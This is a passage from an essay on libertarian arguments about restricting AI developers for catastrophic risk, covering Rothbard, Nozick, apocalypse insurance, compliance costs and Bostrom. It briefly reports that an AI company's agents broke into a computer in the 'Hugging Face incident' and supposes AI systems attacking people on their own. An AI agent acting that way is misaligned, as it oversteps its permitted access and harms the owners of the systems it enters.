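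*Imposed Risk Controversies* (Cato Journal, 1982) examines whether the state may restrict people for creating dangers that nobody intends, such as those from nuclear reactors and from laboratories that keep virulent organisms. Part of the problem is distinguishing risks that people have accepted from risks that others have imposed on them. This is fairly easy for AI catastrophes. Chatbot users may have accepted the risk of bad advice, but an engineered plague would also kill people who have never used a chatbot.

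### Rothbard's rule: wait for the attack

In the same issue of the journal, the economist Murray Rothbard (1982) gives a very strict answer. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* argues that the law should forbid only physical invasions of somebody's body or property and overt acts that imminently threaten such an invasion, not acts that are merely risky. For example, Smith may shoot Jones if Jones points a gun at him, but not if Jones only frowns or owns a gun.

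Rothbard admits that waiting for an attack is dangerous, but he thinks the law can only move risk from one person to another. He discusses an 1896 case in which a shopkeeper, threatened by a rioting mob, shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. Letting frightened people strike early would make shopkeepers safer and policemen less safe. When nobody can tell whether a person is an aggressor, Rothbard would rather let an attack happen than coerce somebody innocent.

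This theory makes all safety regulation illegitimate. Rothbard would make a builder pay if his building collapsed, but he rejects building codes because they burden builders whose buildings stay up. He adds that courts often excuse a builder who obeyed the code. By the same reasoning, the state could not require a company to test an AI model before releasing it.

Once harm has happened, though, Rothbard's theory is harsher than ordinary negligence law, because having taken care is no defence. A man who shoots at an attacker and accidentally hits a bystander must pay the bystander. If breaking into a computer counts as invading property, an AI company, however careful, would owe damages whenever its own agents broke into one, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. But it would owe nothing for what its customers did, because Rothbard holds only the person who commits an act responsible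 for it.

The theory fits catastrophes badly, because the main victims of a plague can't sue and no company could pay for 20 million deaths. It is also hard to believe that law never reduces overall risk, since a rule about which side of the road to drive on makes nearly everyone safer.

Rothbard also denies that anyone can measure the total risk to a society, arguing that risk is subjective and differs from person to person. If he were right, the third premise of the aggregation argument would make no sense. He has a point that nobody can add one person's dread to another's, but calculating a combined probability or an expected number of deaths doesn't require comparing feelings.

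### Why nobody can forbid every risk

A stricter view, that imposing any risk on people without their consent violates their rights, would rule out ordinary activities. David Friedman, an economist who defends a society without government, argues this in his book *The Machinery of Freedom*. A laser beam strong enough to burn down a neighbour's door clearly violates the neighbour's rights, but a flashlight beam differs from it only in strength. Anybody who takes off in a plane creates a small risk of crashing into each house on the route. If everyone in those houses had to consent, nobody could fly. Under the same rule, people might need their neighbours' permission to breathe, since breath contains carbon dioxide.

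The philosopher Matt Zwolinski makes a similar point about small harms in *Libertarianism and Pollution*. Stealing a nickel is as much theft as stealing $100, so an absolute ban on aggression would also have to cover blowing smoke at somebody. Rothbard tries to exempt radio waves because people can't sense them and nobody has proved them harmful. Zwolinski replies that if owners have an absolute right to control their land, they should decide which invasions to put up with.

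Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, criticizes theories in the tradition of John Locke, which treat property as a natural right. He argues that these theories restrict pollution far more than their supporters expect, but may permit too much when someone exposes others to a danger that happens not to damage anything. For example, a man who fires a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber has caused no damage, but he has not treated the stranger with respect. Railton considers several ways to modify the theories and concludes that they generally create more problems than they solve.

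Friedman avoids the problem by judging rules by their consequences. He asks whether people would be better off if the law forbade a tiny risk, not whether the risk violates a right. For a libertarian who takes this approach, the methods for weighing rare catastrophes against the downsides of regulation still apply. That libertarian can oppose a rule on AI because governments usually regulate badly, but can't object that risk is never a reason for coercion.

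### Nozick: forbid the risk and compensate

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, also begins from natural rights, but he takes risk more seriously than Rothbard does. He considers prohibiting actions whose expected harm exceeds some threshold. But stealing a penny also violates the owner's rights, and if a life is worth $10 million, as in the earlier calculations, a one-in-a-billion chance of death amounts to a penny of expected harm. A threshold low enough to prohibit the theft would therefore also prohibit much of ordinary life. Nozick sees no principled way to determine, within a natural-rights theory, which probabilities are too high.

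The state could forbid a risky act. It could also allow the act on the condition that the person compensates whoever gets hurt, or everyone exposed to the risk.

Nozick thinks that paying the injured afterwards is often not enough, partly because of fear. Somebody who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. The payment would also do nothing for the people he frightened but didn't injure. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and the person who causes one may not have the money. Both problems arise in an AI catastrophe.

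Fear by itself doesn't justify a ban. Nozick adds that an act must cross the boundary of somebody's rights before a government may consider forbidding it, so a government couldn't outlaw a harmless program because films had made people afraid of AI. He also wonders whether people who grew up with a danger would stop fearing it. If so, fear would be a rather shallow reason for a ban.

For acts that might harm others, he proposes a principle of compensation: the public may forbid such an act to make itself safer, but it must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. For example, it may stop a man with epilepsy from driving even though he might never have had an accident, but it then owes him some help, perhaps with taxi fares. The principle covers only people who lose a normal and important part of life, so the public would owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers.

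Compensating the people a rule restricts suits some AI rules well. DNA screening costs laboratories little, and the government could cover that cost. A small company barred from releasing its only model would lose its business, so it would have a much larger claim to compensation. What the public owes the developer of an extremely powerful system depends on whether building one is more like driving or more like Russian roulette, which is roughly the question already in dispute.

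In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's larger project fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, it seems fair that the people a ban makes safer should help those it disadvantages.

### One developer among many

The aggregation argument creates another difficulty, because no single person is responsible for the large total risk. Similarly, a million cars can make a city's air dangerous even though each car's fumes do hardly any harm.

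Rothbard treats each polluter as a separate wrongdoer and requires the victim to prove beyond reasonable doubt who caused which part of the injury. He approves of a court's decision to dismiss as unmanageable a suit against 293 companies on behalf of the more than seven million residents of Los Angeles County. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in his *EconLog Book Club* that if a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove that any one of them caused any one injury, so they can all carry on, even though Rothbard regards pollution as aggression.

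Rothbard offers a partial solution. If roads were private, residents could sue a road's owner for the fumes from its traffic, and the owner would then set emission rules for cars. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a company that rents out computing power. If courts made it pay for damage from attacks launched from its machines, it would have a reason to set safety rules for its customers. But those rules wouldn't apply to an attacker who downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer.

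The comparison with exhaust fails for many AI dangers. Suppose 1,000 developers each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 20 million people. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 1 per cent. Unlike a driver, each developer could cause the whole disaster alone, and each one's work carries an expected toll of 200 deaths. That is the reason to restrict any one of them, and it would be just as strong if the other 999 went out of business. The combined probability matters to a legislature deciding whether a general law is worth passing, but it doesn't make any single developer more dangerous.

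Other AI dangers do resemble smog. Every company might cut its safety testing because its rivals have done so, or dozens of slightly careless releases might together give attackers what they need. Restricting only one company would then burden it and achieve almost nothing. A restriction makes sense only if it binds every company, and each then gets the others' restraint in return for its own. Nozick's approach handles this poorly because it treats each risky act separately, as something one person does to another.

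Neither kind of danger makes a developer responsible for the whole list of catastrophes. The probabilities in the six-pathway example add up to 3 per cent, but a company that sells protein-design software might contribute only to the pathogen pathway. If that pathway has a 0.5 per cent chance and the company accounts for a hundredth of it, the company's share is 1 in 20,000. That is still 1,000 expected deaths, which may well justify a rule. But a legislator who defends the rule by citing the 3 per cent is blaming the company for risks that other people create.

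### Paying people before anything happens

Nate Soares, who wants an international halt to superintelligence, has argued that even a hardline libertarian should object to what AI companies are doing. If a factory fills the neighbourhood with lead dust, its owner should pay for the damage. Someone who gambles with other people's lives but couldn't pay for the damage keeps any winnings and leaves the losses to others. Soares regards this as a form of theft.

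Ordinary liability insurance doesn't help if the disaster is extinction, because an insurer would sell a policy cheaply, knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", under which a developer must pay everyone it endangers, in advance, enough to make the risk acceptable to them. A company that can't afford this would have to stop. Soares doesn't think the world could run such a scheme at present, and he calls for governments to enforce a halt because he sees no better alternative.

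#### Price

At the $10 million a life used earlier, a developer would owe $800 trillion for a 1 per cent chance of extinction, several times what the world produces in a year. For a one-in-a-million chance, the bill would be $10 a person, or $80 billion in all. People disagree about the probability by at least this factor of 10,000, so whoever chose the probability would decide whether AI companies survived. The $10 million is also an American figure. Many people in poor countries would accept far less for the same risk, so the scheme would put a low price on endangering them.

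The bill is smaller for disasters that humanity survives, such as the six in the running example, for which it is $750 a person over ten years, or $6 trillion in total. The scheme would also make the bill easy to divide among many developers, because what each one owed would not depend on what the others did. A developer with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 20 million people would owe 25 cents to each person on Earth, or $2 billion in total.

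Some people would accept less compensation for the risk because they expect AI to cure diseases or make them rich. A company might offer them a share of its future wealth instead of cash, and Soares would let companies borrow against their future success. But such a promise costs the company nothing today, so it would do little to stop a reckless one.

#### Consent

People would also demand very different sums, and some would refuse any sum. If everyone had to agree, one person could veto all AI research and, by the same rule, all air travel. If a court set the price, people would have to give up their safety for a sum they had never accepted.

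Nozick distinguishes two ideas of fair payment. Full compensation is just enough to leave a person no worse off. Market compensation is what the person would have obtained by bargaining beforehand, and it is usually more. He thinks the best way to find the market amount is to let people bargain. But 8 billion people, many of them too young to bargain, cannot all do so.

#### Collection

Some authority would have to judge how dangerous each developer is and shut down those that didn't pay for the risk they create. It would need much the same discretion as a regulator, so a libertarian has the same reasons to distrust it. Its officials could also charge developers for imaginary harms. Rothbard would reject any such charge because it falls on people who have attacked nobody.

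These problems probably rule out the scheme as a policy. But Soares is right that developers are not the only people whose rights are at stake. A libertarian who thinks imposing a serious risk on people can violate their rights has grounds to object to a reckless AI company, as well as to the government that wants to regulate it.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor judge a restriction by whether the government can explain it to the people it burdens, not by whether a developer violates anyone's rights. Somebody who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability has to justify doing so to the public, and can only if the forecaster has given reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is especially important when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A ban on open models, which anyone can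 download and run, would require the people who benefit from them to give them up because of a speculative danger.

Tokson replies that their principle, taken seriously, would strike down much of existing law and prevent most new regulation. He is right if the principle rules out laws based on any belief that reasonable people reject, because minimum wages, zoning rules and drug laws all rest on such beliefs.

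The belief that a powerful model is safe enough to release is also controversial, and people who reject it have to live with the danger anyway. The reply that only coercion needs a justification, and that a company coerces nobody by releasing a model, assumes that imposing a risk on people is not itself a wrong. That assumption is close to Rothbard's view and just as controversial.

A milder version of the principle is more convincing. It requires that citizens be able to examine the government's evidence, even if they disagree with its conclusion. A minister defending DNA screening can describe how an attacker would obtain a pathogen and which step the rule makes harder. But if a minister bans open models because the median expert in a tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent, the minister can't explain where that figure comes from.

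If some entries on the list rest only on hunches, a government could leave them out of the combined probability and check whether the rule's benefits still outweigh its burdens. Leaving them out would greatly change the case for a general halt but would hardly affect the case for DNA screening, which depends only on the pathogen entry.

Other defenders of liberty put the burden of proof entirely on the government. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* treats the precautionary principle as a threat to the freedom to innovate. It cites Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 guidelines, under which the government may act only after the fact and must prove that a rule is needed. Some American states have since adopted a similar presumption in right-to-compute laws.

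But de Sola Pool wrote his guidelines for electronic speech. People can answer a false claim, and a court can punish a libel after publication. Neither remedy works against a plague, so his guidelines give good reason to oppose rules about a chatbot's political opinions but less reason to oppose rules about its help with pathogens.

### Restricting toolmakers for what other people do

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary measures, such as preventing companies from selling dangerous products. They define an extraordinary intervention by three features:

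- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm. For instance, it restricts the company that makes a tool instead of the criminal who misuses it.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

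Narayanan and Kapoor treat these three features as matters of degree. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all of them, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. The table applies the definition to four possible measures.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that makes sellers screen DNA orders | Yes | Yes, sellers and laboratories | No |
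| A statute that bans powerful open models | Yes | Yes, developers and users | No |
| A statute that makes developers contain their own AI agents | Yes | No | No |
| An emergency order that stops a release for fear of misuse | Yes | Yes, the developer | Yes |

DNA screening and a ban on open models match on the three features, although the ban takes away far more freedom, so the features don't measure how heavy a burden is. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this by adding that an intervention is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative would work.

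Their objection to burdening toolmakers also applies only to some of the listed catastrophes, such as those in which a terrorist misuses a model. If an AI system attacks people on its own, its developer is about as directly responsible as anyone can be.

Even for misuse, the objection isn't decisive. It has some force, because most users of a general-purpose tool are innocent and a restriction takes the tool away from them too. But most people think the law may require a shop that sells explosives to check its customers, even if the shop itself hasn't harmed anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, so they disagree with moderate supporters of regulation largely about how much evidence a restriction needs.

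They are more worried about how far the restrictions would go. They expect rivals to match the leading models within months, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would need ever tighter controls. It might begin by restricting open models, then require approval for each release and eventually limit where researchers may travel. Later technologies would raise the same fears, so the government could end up with permanent power over what people build and publish. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

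That demand is reasonable, and some rules meet it more easily than others. The duty to screen DNA orders has a fairly clear limit, because it applies to people who sell DNA. With a power to block any model with "dangerous capabilities", officials decide how far the power extends.

### Ball's case for a limited state

Ball also fears growing state power, but this fear leads him to support some regulation. He regards the state as a tragic necessity and gives four reasons for letting it manage catastrophic risks from the misuse of AI. These include that catastrophes are very bad, that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent damage far larger than they could pay for.

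His last reason, which he thinks may be the most important, is that the state will intervene whatever libertarians say. Once security officials realise that AI models can serve as weapons, he expects them to seize as much control as they can and perhaps keep the best models from the public. He calls a state monopoly on advanced AI "the ultimate dystopia". He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will at best gain a little time, and would do better to help define a narrow role for the state before it acts. He agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen that governments should have some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much.

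The appeal to national defence should carry weight with anyone who accepts a minimal state, since such a state exists only to protect people from violence. But by itself, the appeal justifies force only against attackers. Ball still needs a reason to burden developers who aren't attacking anyone, and Nozick's principle of compensation could provide one.

The prediction about the state depends only on officials coming to believe in the danger, not on the combined probability being high or even calculable. Someone who thinks the aggregation argument is worthless could therefore still support a narrow law on Ball's grounds.

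But a narrow law might also make it easier for the state to take control later. A reader commenting on Ball's essay worries that a light review of models before release could become full control under a later administration. The private institutions that Ball wants between officials and developers are meant to prevent this, but they can do so only if the officials he fears let them stay independent.

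## Counting what regulation costs, including its own rare disasters

A rule on AI costs money and delays useful products, and it may create dangers of its own. A legislator has to weigh these drawbacks against the risk the rule removes. Some critics expect the drawbacks to be so great that they favor letting people try nearly any new technology and correct the mistakes afterwards.

### Learning from mistakes

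In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Adam Thierer argues for permissionless innovation over the precautionary principle. He would leave the courts, product recalls and consumer law to deal with any harm afterwards. He argues that most faults appear only when people use a product, so a regulator who tries to find them all beforehand will forbid harmless things and still miss faults that nobody foresaw.

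The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked out the theory behind this view. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) responded to people who took the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as proof that society runs too many risks. He argued that people learn by making errors, so a society that required a guarantee against error before any trial could do nothing new. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

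Nine years later Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety*, contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means a central authority predicts and prevents dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers once they appear, and learning from them. He thought resilience usually makes people safer. There are far more imaginable dangers than real ones, so an authority that tries to prevent them all will spend most of its money on things that would never have happened.

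Trial and error also makes societies richer, and rich societies survive shocks better. *Carrying the Fire* quotes the example of two earthquakes of similar strength. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while another in Managua a year later killed many thousands. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace.

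Wildavsky saw a place for anticipation as well as resilience. In 1979 he wanted society to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. DNA screening does fairly well on this test because the danger is specific and the remedy is simple, though the danger's probability is uncertain. A general halt to AI does much worse because nobody can say with confidence which dangers it would prevent or how governments would enforce it.

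### When there may be no second trial

People can learn from an error only if some of them survive it. Wildavsky argued that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, and warns that the environment may be nearing a point from which it cannot recover.

Wildavsky's inference is especially weak for rare catastrophes. Suppose each generation's new technologies save millions of lives but also have a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, and the survivors would see the same unbroken record of improvement as if the risk had been zero.

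Wildavsky also wanted many small units to take separate risks, so that society as a whole stays safe. As Short points out, this works only if one unit's failure doesn't bring down the others. AI products meet that condition poorly where thousands of them rely on the same few models.

Trial and error still works for most AI faults. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice harms a few people, and its maker can correct it. Even the Hugging Face incident did limited damage, and people learned a good deal from it about how AI agents behave. Trial and error can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A plague that killed 20 million people would leave survivors who could learn, but only after a terrible loss, and nobody can recall a pathogen or a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

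Thierer's exception for extreme harms can be read in two ways. He reserves the strictest controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". If one of these features is enough, an engineered plague qualifies however unlikely it is, but if the harm must also be highly probable, none of the catastrophes in the aggregation argument qualifies. He accepts some limits on nuclear and chemical technologies because misuse could be so dangerous, which favours the first reading.

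### What compliance costs

Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, companies with the largest AI models or computing clusters would have had to report to the department every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. This is one of the few official estimates for a rule on the most powerful AI systems. Business groups called it far too low, and the head of one technology company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

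Even the highest of these guesses comes to about $12 million a year for all 15 companies, or $122 million over ten years. A catastrophe that killed 20 million people, spread evenly across the world's population, would kill about 850,000 Americans, a loss of $8.5 trillion at $10 million a life. The reporting duty would break even if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 70,000 over the ten years. That is a small reduction, but a report does not prevent anything by itself, so supporters of the duty would have to explain how officials would use the reports.

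California's proposed rules on privacy and automated decisions have more detailed cost estimates. Economists working for the state asked people in industry how long the work would take, and estimated that a business would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that would cost $6,768. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to do an assessment, so they averaged the totals for a quarter, half and all of them. This gave an estimated cost of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year.

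Rinehart reasonably objects that a rule meant for every business should have a cost estimate that covers every business, which would be $354 million in the first year. He also points out that a small firm may have to hire a consultant at $148 an hour. But his ten-year total is too high. He puts the present value of the official figures at $4 billion to $7 billion, but $207 million in the first year and up to $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most about $0.8 billion. His total for the rules on automated decisions is also too high, by a factor of about ten.

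Government estimates contain large errors too. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 estimates of the time and money paperwork takes in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that complying with the strictest version of the law then under discussion would cost 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a general-purpose model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules for such models, so a critic may suspect it of choosing low figures, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative.

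Estimates for whole economies are much larger and mostly come from opponents of the rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination will leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The James Madison Institute calculates that stringent AI rules could cost Florida $38 billion a year for a decade. The CCIA, an association of technology companies, claims that the federal government would collect $561 billion more revenue if it overrode state AI laws.

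These estimates depend heavily on how much growth the modeller expects AI to add and how much of that growth the rules would prevent. None of the three is for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. S&P Global quotes a representative of app developers who expects differing state laws to hurt small businesses but concedes that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

A rule's cost can also lead to deaths, because poorer people spend less on their health and safety. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* attributes to Wildavsky the minimum test that any safety rule must save more people than it kills. If every $50 million of cost leads to one death, the $2 billion rule from the earlier example kills 40 people. If the rule cuts a 3 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths by a tenth, to 2.7 per cent, it saves 300 people on average and passes the test. An analyst who has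 already counted the $2 billion shouldn't also subtract the 40 deaths, because they are part of what people lose by paying that money.

### Delay, and the record of drug approval

A rule that requires approval before release also delays the product's benefits. Tegmark's proposed AI agency would copy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the debate over the FDA's delays shows how hard it is to estimate the harm they cause.

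In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took about nine months to approve misoprostol, a drug that prevents stomach ulcers in people who take certain painkillers. Critics estimate that the delay led to up to 15,000 deaths. They start from 10,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from such ulcers and assume that the drug would have prevented 94 per cent of them during the months of review. Their estimate is an upper limit at best, because they also assume that every patient at risk would have taken the drug from the first day. The FDA's defenders can point to thalidomide, which a cautious reviewer kept off the American market in the early 1960s while it caused severe malformations in thousands of children elsewhere.

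A later change in the law gave economists better evidence than anecdotes. From 1992, drug companies paid fees to the agency, which hired more staff and worked to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at 56,000, as an extreme upper limit. That same year, however, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems. Agency staff disputed their data.

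On balance, the evidence suggests that faster drug approval saved lives. But a dangerous drug hurts only the people who take it, and the harm stops when the company withdraws it, so this evidence is a better guide to regulating an AI system that reads X-rays than to regulating a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The harm from delaying AI depends on benefits that nobody has measured yet, but a legislator can still work out how large they would have to be to matter. Suppose AI systems would save a million lives a year worldwide, and a rule postpones this by a month. The delay would lead to about 83,000 deaths. To offset those deaths, the rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 20 million people by about 0.4 percentage points, or about a seventh of the 3 per cent total. Delaying one company's model would do far less harm if people could use a rival's in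 the meantime.

### Advantages for large companies

Many compliance costs hardly vary with company size. The 120 hours for a Californian risk assessment are more than 1 per cent of a year's work for a firm of five people, and less than a thousandth of 1 per cent for a firm of 10,000. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes the European law as especially burdensome for small firms and individual developers, who often lack the legal expertise to interpret it. Regulation may also lead large companies to withhold products. The same study mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty.

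Wildavsky thought this effect made society less safe as well as less competitive. If only large organisations can afford to comply with the rules, they will all tend to guard against the same predicted dangers in the same way, so an unpredicted one may hurt everybody at once. Regulation can therefore increase the dependence between failures, which is a drawback for anyone worried about catastrophes.

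Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, has a similar worry about private bodies that would check AI systems under a government licence. These bodies would need access to the companies' systems and the power to suspend certificates, so they would still need the state's backing. He expects that having only a few licensed checkers would slow the spread of defensive AI tools. One could add that each outsider with access to a powerful model creates another opportunity for someone to steal it.

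Safety measures can also interfere with each other. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky and Nichols considered this one of the main threats to safety at American nuclear plants, where regulators had kept adding safety systems without recognising the risk.

### The catastrophes that a government could cause

The aggregation argument also works against regulation. A critic can list several political disasters that a rule might make more likely, admit that each is improbable, and claim that together they are too probable to ignore.

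| Danger | Rule most likely to add to it | Why repeal might not undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The state becomes the sole owner of advanced AI | A licence for every powerful model | Officials could use the systems against their opponents |
| Mass surveillance | A ban on possessing certain models | Opponents couldn't organise in private |
| Censorship | Official approval before researchers publish | People couldn't openly criticise the rule |
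| A hostile country gains a technical lead | A halt in one country only | The rival might already have used its lead |

This list needs the same care as the list of AI catastrophes. State ownership, surveillance and censorship overlap heavily because a dictatorship would probably practise all three, so someone who gives each its own probability may be counting one dictatorship three times. The loss of a technical lead is more independent of these dangers, and a weak government can cause it at least as easily as a strong one.

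The critic must also count only the risk that the rule adds. If these dangers would have a combined probability of 1 per cent over ten years without a licensing law, and 1.1 per cent with it, the law adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. If it also lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3 to 2.7 per cent, it removes 0.3 points. An opponent who cites the full 1 per cent makes the same mistake as a supporter who cites the full 3 per cent. A law on DNA screening would add almost nothing to any row of the table.

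The evidence for these estimates is mixed. There have been many dictatorships and secret police forces, so we know governments can do such things, whereas no AI system has ever taken over a country. But safety rules are best compared with other safety rules, and regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants have raised costs and delayed products in many democracies without bringing down any of them. AI may be different, because it could make surveillance much cheaper and would then be far more useful to a would-be dictator than unapproved drugs are.

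In 2008 Bryan Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one remains. These are guesses with no track record, and anyone who rejects forecasts of extinction from AI for that reason should reject Caplan's figures too. But they do imply that he would worry far more about a world authority over AI than about a national testing requirement.

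### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the world may nevertheless need much stronger governments. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from easily available materials, he argues, some people would have done so, and cities would not have survived.

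Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes, and no world body can reliably stop a state from doing so. His remedies are far more effective policing and global government. As an extreme case, he imagines everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, so that officials can step in as soon as somebody starts to build a weapon. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant.

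This is the aggregation argument applied to all future inventions. If each of a thousand inventions independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. But the same arithmetic applies to the remedy. If a world government with these powers has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical each year, there is a 39 per cent chance that it does so within a century. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a world government also risks collective suicide, because its worst decision would bind everybody, whereas separate countries can make different mistakes.

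Bostrom may still be right that some technologies would require such powers. That is a reason to find out whether a particular danger is a black ball before building the surveillance system, and few of the AI catastrophes on the list clearly qualify. For example, an attack with an AI-assisted pathogen still requires materials and a laboratory, which governments can monitor without putting everyone under surveillance.

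### Controls that have to keep tightening

The danger of ever stronger controls is more immediate for rules that try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, models anyone can run on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that only the most advanced models pose today. Suppose training a dangerous model costs $100 million now and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. It would be about $400,000 after five years and about $15,000 after eight. A government that wants to keep such models scarce could start by monitoring a handful of companies, but would eventually have to monitor anyone with a decent computer.

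Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) compares restricting AI with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The nuclear effort has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI, so they expect controls to keep tightening. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced AI could help someone kill many people, but thinks a strict attempt to stop its spread would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

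Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about a permanent ban on the spread of dangerous models. Their argument is weaker against measures that only delay that spread, and they regard export controls on advanced chips as a modest step. The argument also depends on a chain of events, so each step needs its own probability estimate. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a law restricting open models leads to mandatory approval for every release, a 40 per cent chance that this leads to control over what researchers publish, and a 20 per cent chance that officials then use that control to silence political opponents. The chance of all three happening is 4 per cent, which is serious but far from inevitable.

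In their own historical examples, government power sometimes expanded and sometimes was curbed. The wave of terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance. In 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting bomb-making instructions on the internet, but Congress eventually passed a much narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but it later abandoned the restrictions after court rulings and a change of policy.

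### The same standards for both lists

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* proposes a test for any AI rule, based on decades of practice in American regulation. The rule's supporters should demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, and list and rank the alternatives. The institute complains that most proposals for AI rules lack evidence, but it admits that critics can also lack detail. The test is just as useful for claims about the harm that rules do. Someone who says that licensing will lead to tyranny should explain how, say what would prevent it, and estimate how much more likely licensing makes it.

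A fair comparison applies the same standards to the risks of AI and the risks of regulating it. Anyone who rounds a 0.2 per cent chance of a plague down to zero should do the same with a 0.2 per cent chance of dictatorship. Anyone who counts the worst case or allows for unknown dangers on one side should do so on the other.

The burdens of small rules add up, as small risks do. According to Crenshaw, state legislators introduced more than 1,100 bills on AI in 2025. Most bills never become law, but each can seem like a small burden to the legislators who vote on it, just as each risk seemed trivial to the 5,000 town councils. If all 50 states required a 120-hour risk assessment, a small company that sold its product everywhere might need 6,000 hours, about a year's work for three full-time employees. If every state accepted the same assessment, the company would need only 120 hours. The total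 burden lies between that of the most demanding law and the sum for all the laws, so critics who add up the burden of every law may overstate the total.

### Can a mistaken rule be undone?

Supporters of precaution have a good reply to much of this. If regulating needlessly and failing to prevent an extinction seem equally likely, it is better to risk regulating needlessly, because a legislature can repeal a rule but nobody can reverse an extinction.

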